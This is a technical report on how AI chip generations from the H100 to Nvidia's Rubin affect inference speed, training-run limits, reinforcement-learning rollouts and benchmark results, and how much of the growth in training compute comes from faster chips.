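As long as reading the model's weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, adding users does not slow anyone down. For the 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, the two times are equal on an H100 at about 296 users. Each user gets 112 tokens per second, for a total of 33,000. Rubin at 4 bits can serve about 456 users at 1,280 tokens per second each, or 583,000 in total. The total rises 17.7-fold, matching the gain in peak arithmetic, while each user's speed rises 11.5-fold.

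In practice, the caches make it hard to serve 296 users at once. The users would have to share the 50 gigabytes of H100 memory that the parameters leave free. If every token adds 160 kilobytes to the cache, about half the rate of LLaMA 3-70B, each conversation can hold only about 1,000 tokens. The chip also has to read each user's cache separately, so serving more users doesn't reduce the amount of cache it reads per user.

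Erdil analyzes Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. At 100,000 tokens, one conversation's cache takes up 36 gigabytes, while the parameters take up 244 gigabytes. With more than about seven such conversations at once, the chips spend more time reading caches than parameters. At $2 an hour for an H100, the cache reads alone cost about $6 per million tokens.

A model's design can shift the limit on its speed from memory to arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token at the expense of more arithmetic, and Erdil finds that arithmetic often becomes its limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. A new chip that mainly adds FLOP/s would therefore speed up DeepSeek-V3 in long conversations but do little for Mistral Large 2.

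### Speed against cost

Faster generation costs more per token because it requires smaller batches of users spread over more chips, so fewer customers share the cost of each chip. For Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, Erdil estimates a top speed of 122 tokens per second. Even customers who value speed highly would do best at about 61 tokens per second, using eight chips at $1.31 per million tokens, because going faster would cost too much.

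From the V100 through the A100 to the H100, the speed available at a given cost per token rose by only about 25% per generation, and the number of chips needed to reach it halved. Erdil left open whether the trend would continue with Blackwell. These results are theoretical and depend partly on the older GPUs' rental prices, but he checked his model against the speeds and prices of commercial services in 2024.

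The check found one mismatch, in which the leading service ran LLaMA 3-70B faster for its price than the model predicted was possible. Erdil attributes this to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be waiting for memory. If the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, the method doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost, which is roughly the gain from three chip generations that each add 25%.

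### Splitting a training run across chips

In pretraining, memory bandwidth matters less, and the harder problem is keeping tens of thousands of chips busy on the same model. Developers divide the work in four ways, which Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes:

- **Data parallelism:** Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. The groups merge their proposed changes to the parameters once per training step.
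- **Tensor parallelism:** Each chip holds a slice of every matrix. The chips have to combine results after every one or two multiplications, so developers use this method only over very fast links such as NVLink.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** Each chip holds some of the model's layers and passes its results on to the next. To keep the later chips from standing idle, developers cut the batch into small pieces that follow one another through the pipeline.
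- **Expert parallelism:** In a mixture-of-experts model, different chips hold different experts, and the software sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

In a simple pipeline with 8 stages and 8 pieces, the last chip waits 7 turns for its first piece and then works for 8, so it is idle for 7 ÷ 15, or 47%, of the time. With 64 pieces, the idle share falls to 10%. But each chip does less arithmetic per parameter it reads when the pieces are smaller, so memory bandwidth limits it to a lower arithmetic rate. Newer schedules can fill almost all of the idle time, but they use more memory.

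Developers combine these methods because each method's data traffic grows with the number of parts that method creates, while the number of GPUs in the cluster is the product of those numbers. Falcon-180B, for example, used 64 copies × 8 pipeline stages × 8 tensor slices, or 4,096 GPUs.

A larger batch would give more chips something to do, but only up to a point. The software uses each batch to estimate which way to adjust the parameters, and more text makes the estimate less noisy. Beyond the critical batch size the estimate is already good, and extra text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation:

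improvement per step = greatest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

A batch of the critical size gives half of the greatest possible improvement per step. Quadrupling the batch size gives 80%, so four times the computation makes each step only 1.6 times as useful.

### The largest efficient training run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these constraints to calculate how far training can grow. They assume a three-month run, 20 tokens of text per parameter, chips that never fail, and a critical batch size that grows with the sixth root of training compute. They model H100s in groups of eight connected by NVLink, with slower InfiniBand links between the groups.

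For a dense model trained on H100s, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once the training run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is nearly 60 times as large as the 100-day run on 100,000 H100s in the earlier example. In late 2024, Epoch AI expected developers to reach this point in around three years. By its own figures, it would take closer to four, since the largest known run was then 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

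The same calculation gives the slower A100 a higher limit, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The H100's arithmetic had improved more than its memory and links, and a chip with faster arithmetic needs larger blocks of work to cover the time it spends moving data. A batch can supply only so many large blocks. Combining the paper's simplified formulas for the bandwidth limit gives:

largest efficient run ∝ (network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (peak FLOP/s)⁴

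Under this formula, doubling arithmetic speed alone would cut the largest efficient training run to a sixteenth of its size, while doubling all three speeds would quadruple it. The formula is crude, but it reproduces the slight drop from the A100 to the H100.

Developers can still go past this point. If they double the number of chips, total speed rises by roughly 60% to 70% instead of doubling. Communication delays eventually impose a firmer limit, because the steps of training have to follow one another:

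parameters ≤ training time × batch size ÷ (80 × layers × delay per multiplication)

With three months of training, a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication, the formula gives a limit of about 400 trillion parameters, which corresponds to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP of training. Training a model that size would take two billion steps of about 4 milliseconds each, and every step contains 480 multiplications that can't overlap. The formula doesn't include peak FLOP/s, so faster arithmetic wouldn't change this limit.

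Better links would help with the first limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that if NVLink connected every H100 in the cluster, utilisation would not drop until training compute reached 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 20 times the limit for groups of eight. Cutting all delays to a tenth as well would raise that to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Nvidia's newer racks use NVLink to join 72 GPUs instead of 8. *GPUs for LLMs*, a set of study notes, explains that Blackwell needs this because its B200 chip does arithmetic 2.25 times as fast as the H100, so with unchanged links between groups, the batch needed to hide the communication grows by about the same factor. The 2024 paper doesn't simulate a 72-GPU rack, but the limit for one presumably lies between those for groups of eight and for a fully connected cluster, minus any reduction caused by the faster arithmetic.

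The least certain assumption is how fast the critical batch size grows. Epoch AI recalculated the first limit using a faster growth rate from a newly published study, which raised it from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even more optimistic rate in the original paper gives 3 × 10³³. Research on training methods could move the limit much further than any chip on Nvidia's roadmap. Frontier developers may already know the true rate from unpublished experiments.

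### Reinforcement learning depends on inference speed

These limits all concern pretraining. In reinforcement learning, most of the training time goes to the rollout, the inference stage in which the model writes its attempts. The rollout took nearly 70% of the time in *EfficientRollout* (2026) and between 64% and 82% in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), where the share grew with the length of the responses. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a single rollout takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and identifies memory bandwidth as the main constraint.

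Suppose rollouts take 70% of the time in reinforcement learning, and a developer replaces GB200s with Rubin chips. Memory bandwidth rises 2.4-fold and dense 4-bit arithmetic 3.5-fold. If rollouts speed up as much as bandwidth, and everything else as much as arithmetic, reinforcement learning runs 2.7 times as fast. If rollouts speed up by only 25%, because the developer was already close to the top speed for a single response, it runs about 1.5 times as fast.

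The attempts also vary widely in length. Most end early, and the chips that handled them sit idle until the last few finish. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that the inference hardware was idle for 17% to 57% of the rollout. *BatchGen* (2026) describes runs of DeepSeek-R1 on 16 GPUs in which the last eight or fewer attempts, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took up 30% to 80% of the rollout.

More chips do little for these stragglers, because the model still has to generate each one a token at a time. BatchGen spread them across the idle GPUs and switched to 8-bit numbers, but this shortened the rollout by only 5% to 10%. Extra hardware helped tool-using agents somewhat more in *ROSE* (2026), where adding GPUs cut the average rollout from 607 seconds to 435.

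Developers can avoid much of the waiting by updating the model before the slow attempts finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself, which may make training less accurate. All these measurements come from research set-ups, mostly with models far smaller than frontier models, so the shares at leading companies could be quite different.

### Long tasks, tool calls and slow environments

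Training takes at least as long as one attempt multiplied by the number of updates that must happen in sequence. Suppose each attempt takes a million tokens, training needs 1,000 sequential updates, and every update waits for its attempts to finish. At the H100's maximum of 112 tokens per second, one attempt takes 2.5 hours and the whole run takes more than 100 days, no matter how many attempts the developer runs in parallel. At Rubin's 1,280 tokens per second, the run takes 9 days. Both runs would take longer in practice, because the cache of a million-token conversation would slow either chip considerably.

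Now suppose each attempt also spends an hour waiting for tools, for instance while a computer compiles and tests a program. The run takes 145 days on the H100 and 51 on Rubin, so training finishes less than 3 times as fast even though tokens arrive 11.5 times as fast.

Tools already take up much of the time in some kinds of training. *ObsSpec* (2026) found that an agent with 8 billion parameters spent 47% of its time running tools on tasks in a computer terminal and 21% on competition mathematics. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast accelerator could speed up the terminal tasks by a factor of at most 2.1 and the mathematics by at most 4.7. The paper's method predicts a tool's output so that the agent can start its next action before the tool finishes. This saved 9% to 11% on the terminal tasks and nothing on the mathematics.

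Some of the delay comes from cautious programming. *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed two environments in which agents learn to operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. In one, OSWorld, a click and the screenshot that follows took about 2.5 seconds, of which 2 seconds were a fixed pause written into the software. Removing the pause would make that action nearly five times as fast on the same hardware, provided the screen finishes changing before the screenshot is taken.

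Large training runs also need thousands of these environments at once. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's service for supplying them, which at its peak ran 11,858 isolated environments simultaneously. The software delivered a full set in 44% less time than a tuned open-source alternative, and its median delay per command was 2 milliseconds, compared with 14 and 204 for two other systems. A 204-millisecond delay per command adds several minutes to each attempt by an agent that issues thousands of short commands. Better software can remove most of that delay, but an hour-long test still takes an hour unless the developer speeds it up or finds a shorter one that measures the same skill.

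## What benchmarks measure when old and new chips run the same work

A benchmark runs the same job on different hardware, so its results include time spent waiting for memory, links and software, which peak figures omit. In the training tests of November 2026, Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the GB300. In inference tests, Nvidia claims gains of up to 30 times from the GB300 to Rubin, and SemiAnalysis measured gains of up to 100 times from the H100 to the GB300. Most of the difference between these results comes from the choice of test and from software.

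### Training to a fixed quality

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf benchmarks. In MLPerf Training, each company trains a given model on its own hardware, and the result is the number of minutes the model takes to reach a set quality. According to CoreWeave, a cloud company, everyone in the "closed" division has to train the same reference model.

The quality target guards against false speedups. A company could process more tokens per second by rounding its numbers more coarsely. But if the model then learned less from each token, it would need more tokens to reach the target, and training would take longer.

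MLPerf runs are too short to show how a chip holds up over months of training. On the test that uses DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 1,024 Rubin chips need about four minutes, or 71 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train the actual model.

The table gives DeepSeek-V3 results from the November 2026 round, v6.1, as reported in Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* and IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. The GB200's time is calculated from CoreWeave's claim that Rubin was 2.7 times as fast. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the minutes taken, so a lower number means each chip did more work per minute.

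| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 256 | about 48 | 12,200 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,200 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,500 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| Google TPU7x | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,300 |
| Google TPU7x | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 4,100 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |

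At equal cluster sizes, Rubin needs about half as many chip-minutes as the GB300, and the GB300 needs about two-thirds as many as the GB200. The companies submitted these results themselves, and times vary somewhat by operator. CoreWeave took 17.65 minutes on 256 Rubin chips, 9% longer than Nvidia did.

Cluster size can badly distort the comparison. Ten times as many GB300s finish only 5.8 times as fast, because each chip spends more of its time waiting for the others. In clusters of equal size, Rubin is 1.9 times as fast per chip as the GB300, but comparing Nvidia's run on 1,024 Rubin chips with its fastest run, on 10,240 GB300s, would put the figure at 3.3.

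Record times have the same problem. In late 2025, Nvidia reported training Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell chips. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that by June 2026 Microsoft Azure had set a record of 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s. The time fell by 29% because Azure used more chips, and the total chip-minutes rose by 13%.

DeepSeek-V3 is also Rubin's best result. Nvidia (2026) lists its gain over the GB300 on all seven tests:

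| Test | Chips | Rubin's gain over the GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 | 2.0× |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4× |

On six of the seven tests, the gain was no greater than the 1.6-fold rise in peak 16-bit speed. Rubin's dense 4-bit peak is about 2.3 times the GB300's, and no test showed a gain that large. The results are close to the 1.5- to 2-fold gain that *Vera Rubin NVL72* expected for programs without special tuning. Nvidia has had years less to tune software for Rubin than for Blackwell, so Rubin's lead will probably widen.

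Reinforcement learning also gains little from a bigger cluster. CoreWeave finished the Qwen3.5 test in 22.78 minutes on 256 GB200s, and Nvidia's best Rubin time was 10.44 minutes on 1,024 chips. With four times as many chips, all of them newer, the job ran only 2.2 times as fast. Hardwareluxx suspects that the limit is how well companies can split up the job or communication between chips, because it appears on both the GB300 and Rubin.

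### Back to Hopper, and down to 4 bits

The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. In the v5.1 round of 2025, Nvidia claimed that the GB300 was more than 4 times as fast as Hopper at pretraining Llama 3.1 405B and nearly 5 times as fast at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B. Multiplying the first figure by Rubin's gain of about 1.6 on a dense model suggests that training speed per chip has risen at least sixfold since the H100. That is more than the fourfold rise in 16-bit peak speed, but only about a third of the 17.7-fold rise from the H100's 8-bit peak to Rubin's dense 4-bit peak.

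The estimate combines results from different models and includes a change in numerical precision. Nvidia used 4-bit arithmetic for its GB300 entries, but Hopper has no 4-bit floating-point circuits, so it has to use at least 8 bits. A developer who doesn't trust 4-bit training would see a smaller gain.

A four-minute benchmark gives little evidence of whether 4-bit rounding does harm over a full training run. Nvidia's researchers tested this in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mostly in 4 bits and once in 8. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended about 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%.

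Those results are encouraging, but the researchers kept some of the most sensitive layers in 16 bits, and the model was far smaller than a frontier model. In a smaller experiment, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a rival 4-bit format needed 36% more tokens than Nvidia's to reach the same loss. A developer who picked the wrong format could lose about as much as Rubin gains over the GB300 on some of the MLPerf tests.

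### Four inference benchmarks

An inference system can serve a few users quickly or many users slowly. A benchmark therefore has to either fix the speed each user gets and measure how much the system can serve at that speed, or measure this capacity across the full range of speeds.

SemiAnalysis measures the curve in its open-source benchmark InferenceX. The older version sends requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and repeats the test with different numbers of users. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran DeepSeek R1 on nearly 1,000 GPUs in *InferenceX v2*. Nvidia and AMD gave them access to hardware, and engineers from both companies helped tune it.

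In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added a test based on real work. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replays 393 of the firm's own recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on each system. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, so a system that still has those turns cached avoids nearly all the work of reading them again.

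Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a similar test, in which agents fix problems in public code repositories over up to 200 turns. The test has three service levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The easiest requires 20 tokens per second and a first token within 10 seconds, and the hardest requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within 3 seconds. At least 75% of requests must meet the speed target, and at least 95% must meet the first-token limit. The software doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then searches for the highest number that passes.

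AgentPerf isn't entirely neutral between old and new chips. Forkast reports that Artificial Analysis developed it with Nvidia. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system for the first results, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that the H200 may have more room for improvement.

The newest of the four is MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons introduced in November 2026. It uses coding and office tasks and checks that the agents still complete them correctly. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives Nvidia's results for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result. Nvidia also says Blackwell Ultra (the GB300's generation) had the best results on the widest range of models in MLPerf Inference, an older MLCommons suite, but that ranking doesn't show how much faster the new chips were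 than the old ones.

| Benchmark and model | Chips compared | Gain | Who reports the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceX, DeepSeek R1 | GB300 and H100 | up to 100× | SemiAnalysis |
| InferenceX, DeepSeek R1, 8-bit on both | GB300 and H100 | up to 65× | SemiAnalysis |
| AgentX, Qwen3.5 | B300 and H100 | 12× per dollar | SemiAnalysis |
| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 and H200 | up to 15× per megawatt | Nvidia |
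| AgentX, Kimi K3 | GB300 and H200 | up to 80× per megawatt | Nvidia |
| AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 and H200 | 24× per megawatt, 41× per chip | calculated from figures in Wccftech |
| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Rubin and GB300 | up to 30× per megawatt | Nvidia |
| Endpoints, Kimi K3 | Rubin and GB300 | 11× per watt, 28× per chip | calculated from Nvidia's figures |

The claims of 15, 80 and 30 times come from Nvidia's own interpretation of the AgentX data. The AgentPerf row uses the agent counts in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, which lists 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200.

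### Why the gains range from 2 to 100

The required response speed has the largest effect, which a simplified example can show. Suppose a chip reads 30 gigabytes of parameters for every token, plus 1 gigabyte of cache per user, and memory bandwidth is the only limit. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second and the GB300 reads 8, which is 2.4 times as much. The number of users each chip can serve is then:

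users = bandwidth ÷ (tokens per second × 1 GB) − 30

| Tokens per second for each user | Users on an H100 | Users on a GB300 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 130 | 3.5× |
| 80 | 11 | 70 | 6.4× |
| 100 | 3 | 50 | 17× |
| 110 | 0 | 42 | no limit |

The chips are the same in every row. As the required speed approaches the H100's maximum, the H100 can serve very few users, and the ratio rises without limit. A company that reports a gain of "up to" some number can choose a speed near the old chip's maximum. Nvidia's 30-fold gain for Rubin is for 160 tokens per second, which is probably close to the GB300's maximum on this model.

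Precision explains part of the 100-fold result. Patel and colleagues compared the GB300 at 4 bits with the H100 at 8 bits. When both chips ran at 8 bits, the largest gain was 65-fold, so the 4-bit format accounts for a factor of about 1.5.

The links between chips also affect performance. The B200 and GB200 use the same Blackwell processor, but Nvidia connects B200s by NVLink in groups of 8 and GB200s in racks of 72. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, a GB200 produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens per second per user, it had almost no advantage, because the system could serve so few users at once that the job fitted on eight chips.

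In AgentX, the eight-chip B200 and B300 systems produced more per dollar than the racks did on MiniMax M3, a smaller model. Quilici and colleagues attribute this to the racks' higher cost, a lack of well-tuned software for spreading the model across many chips, and the program that routes requests, which can become the bottleneck.

The measured gain also depends on whether the benchmark divides output by chips or by power. In the Endpoints test, 32 Rubin chips produced 41,414 tokens per second on 101 kilowatts, and 48 GB300s produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts. Per chip, Rubin produced 28 times as many tokens. But each Rubin chip's share of the power was 2.5 times as large, so the gain per watt was only 11-fold. In per-megawatt figures, Artificial Analysis counts only the power of the GPU and its memory, whereas SemiAnalysis includes the rest of the data centre.

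Rubin's memory bandwidth is 2.4 times the GB300's at Nvidia's current figure of 19.2 terabytes per second, and would be only 2.75 times at the 22 terabytes announced in January, so a 28-fold gain per chip is somewhat suspect. Each GB300 was handling one request, while each Rubin chip was handling 32. The requirement of 50 tokens per second may have hurt the GB300 in the way the example shows, but weak software is another likely cause. In August, AMD's MI355X had outperformed the GB300 per dollar on part of the Kimi K3 curve, which suggests that Nvidia's software for this model still needed a lot of improvement.

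### Software gains on the same chip

SemiAnalysis repeats its tests as the software changes, so its records show how much performance improves without a new chip. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, SemiAnalysis tested it on the first day and over the following six weeks. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report these gains:

| Chip | Gain | Period |
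|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | more than 100× | 26 days |
| Nvidia B300 | 3× | less than a week |
| Nvidia B200 | about 1.7× per megawatt | six weeks |

The 100-fold gain reflects AMD's poor start more than the general value of good software. On the first day, the MI355X could run the model only at 8 bits, and each user got one or two tokens per second. Many operations ran on slow, general-purpose code. AMD's engineers replaced that code with programs written for the chip and got the model's 4-bit parameters working.

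The B200's gain is a better guide because its software worked from the start. At 50 tokens per second per user, its output rose in six weeks from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, with no new hardware. That gain is as large as Rubin's over the GB300 on most of the MLPerf training tests, and operators could get it on every B200 they already owned.

These gains shrink as the software matures. On DeepSeek R1, Patel and colleagues saw no improvement on the H200 in four months because it was already close to its theoretical limit. Over a similar period, the B200's throughput doubled at some speeds. A comparison made soon after a model's release therefore partly measures which chip the programmers worked on first. For Kimi K3, Quilici and colleagues note that Nvidia and the developers of vLLM, a widely used inference program, had not concentrated on Hopper, which must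 account for some of the 80-fold difference Nvidia claims.

Fast software can also produce wrong output, which a benchmark that counts only tokens per second would not detect. For more than a week, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM could run DeepSeek V4 Pro without crashing but produced invalid text, because its code was written for lists of 4,096 numbers and the model uses lists of 7,168. Shan and colleagues found the error and fixed it themselves.

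Training software also improves. Hardwareluxx puts the gains on unchanged hardware in MLPerf Training v6.1 at about 20% for AMD and 20% to 85% for Nvidia, depending on the model. In June 2026, Nvidia listed a DeepSeek-V3 time of 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. By November, the same number of GB300s took 1.53 minutes, a speedup of about a third.

### More memory on the same processor

The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic circuits, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. If the software and power limits are the same, any difference in their benchmark results comes from memory.

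For a job limited by arithmetic, such as most pretraining, the H200 should be no faster than the H100. When generating text for the same number of users, it can be up to 1.4 times as fast, in line with its higher bandwidth. Its extra memory capacity can matter much more than its bandwidth. At 8 bits, LLaMA 3-70B fills 70 gigabytes, which leaves 10 gigabytes for the cache on an H100 and 71 on an H200. With a 16-bit cache, the H100 can hold about 30,000 tokens of conversation and the H200 about 217,000. A benchmark with long conversations could therefore show a large gain even though the two chips have identical FLOP/s.

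AgentX measured a similar effect on Blackwell. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters take up the same space on both, so the room left for the cache roughly doubles. An eight-chip B300 system held about 43 million tokens in its fast memory, compared with 22 million for the B200. Even with 384 sessions running at once on the B300 system, 91% of the input it needed was already in that memory. The figure for the B200 system was 73% with about half as many sessions, and it fetched nearly 20% more from the server's ordinary memory, which is slower.

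### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's index doesn't involve running any software, so software differences don't affect it. In Li's model, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, and Rubin has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

The index's ratios of 8 and 2.2 are both far below the largest claims for the same chips. AgentPerf's results imply 41 times as many agents per GB300 as per H200, about five times the index's ratio. The two tests use different workloads, but the speed targets and the weaker tuning of the H200 probably explain much of the gap. For Rubin, the index is only slightly above the best MLPerf training result. The index's ratios are the better starting point for estimating what the hardware alone contributes.

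A real GB300 system running Kimi K3 reached only about half the throughput the index predicted. The ratio of 8 still holds if the H200 also reaches half of its prediction, but the real ratio is nearer 4 if the H200's more mature software brings it close to its full prediction.

Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*, 18 November 2026). The world's 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from buyers moving to chips that suit agents better. Blackwell chips made up 50% of the arithmetic capacity but about 73% of the capacity for agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Google's TPU v7 supplied another 14%.

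Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The move from Hopper to Blackwell was also an unusually large step. Replacing an H200 with a GB300 multiplies an operator's capacity by 8, but replacing that GB300 with Rubin multiplies it by only 2.2, so operators will have to buy more chips to keep capacity growing as fast.

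## How much of the growth in training compute comes from faster chips

Developers have increased training compute much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Between the V100 and Rubin, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chip rose by only about 46% a year. The amount of hardware companies have installed has grown faster than chip speed but more slowly than training compute.

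| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | 2023 to 2025 | about 4× |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | since August 2024 | about 3.3× |
| Total capacity of all AI chips sold so far | since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Capacity of the chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Speed of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× |

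All six estimates come from Epoch AI. Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, which is partly why the total has risen faster than recent quarterly sales.

The largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024 and would reach about 6 million by January 2028 if that trend continued. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. Unless a developer builds a bigger site or builds one faster than Epoch AI expects, this growth will slow.

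The number of H100s a chip is equivalent to also depends on the numerical precision used. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from peak 8-bit speed, so it counts one Rubin chip as almost nine H100s. For a developer who trains at 16 bits, a Rubin chip is only as fast as four H100s. As companies install Rubin chips, capacity in H100-equivalents will therefore grow faster than capacity for 16-bit training.

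### Splitting the growth in logarithms

Training compute is the product of chip speed, number of chips, utilisation and run length. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so each factor gets a share of the total:

share from faster chips = ln(yearly growth in speed per chip) ÷ ln(yearly growth in training compute)

If chips become twice as fast and a developer uses four times as many, compute rises eightfold, which is three doublings. One of the three comes from faster chips, so their share of the growth is a third.

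Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor grew, mainly using the ten largest models at any time since 2018. The last column below divides the logarithm of each growth rate by the logarithm of 5.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Range | Share of 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 21% |
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 33% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 26% |
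| Higher utilisation | 1.1× | 1.0–1.2 | 6% |
| Not accounted for | 1.25× | – | 14% |

The last row accounts for the gap between the four measured rates, which multiply to only about 4, and Epoch AI's 5-fold estimate. Epoch AI knows the number of chips for some models and the run length for others, and the 5-fold estimate covers a somewhat different set of models and years. For models with all three main factors on record, the product of those factors grew 4.3-fold a year, close to the 4.2-fold growth in recorded training compute. The utilisation estimate is the weakest because it rests on only 22 models.

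Faster chips account for a larger share of the growth if the data start in 2017, because speed per chip then grows by 1.6 times a year instead of 1.41. Nvidia introduced tensor cores that year, so the earlier start probably captures part of the one-off jump in speed they brought. Faster chips account for 29% of 5-fold growth at a rate of 1.6, and 19% at 1.36, the bottom of the range. Epoch AI's range of 4- to 6-fold for total growth widens the possible share to between 17% and 34%.

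The 21% share from faster chips is still a lot of computing. If chips had not improved, but developers had used the same number of them for the same run lengths, training compute would have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and the 10,000-fold increase would have taken 7.3 years instead of 5.7. This calculation assumes that slower chips would not have changed developers' choices. Developers might have bought more chips to make up the difference, or they might have found large runs too expensive and spent less.

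A calculation based on spending gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. If compute rises 5-fold a year, each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute every year. On a logarithmic scale, that improvement accounts for 22% of the growth in compute, and higher spending on extra chips or longer runs accounts for the other 78%.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the number of chips in leading systems and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Together they increased the systems' computing speed roughly 2.5 times a year, with each accounting for half the growth. Training compute also depends on how long developers run a machine, how well they use it, and whether they combine it with others, so faster chips account for a smaller share of its growth.

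It is hard to tell whether the 5-fold trend still holds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The largest run with a public estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend implies a largest run of around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in November 2026. Colossus 2 could do such a run in about 80 days at 40% utilisation, but that doesn't show that anyone has done one.

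### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Longer runs have contributed more to the growth than faster chips have, and this source will probably run out first. A developer with a fixed release date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute from a run of length T is proportional to:

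T × e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is T = 1 ÷ g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year and T is 1 ÷ 1.4 years, or 8.6 months. Faster progress in chips shortens the best run because being locked into old hardware becomes a greater disadvantage.

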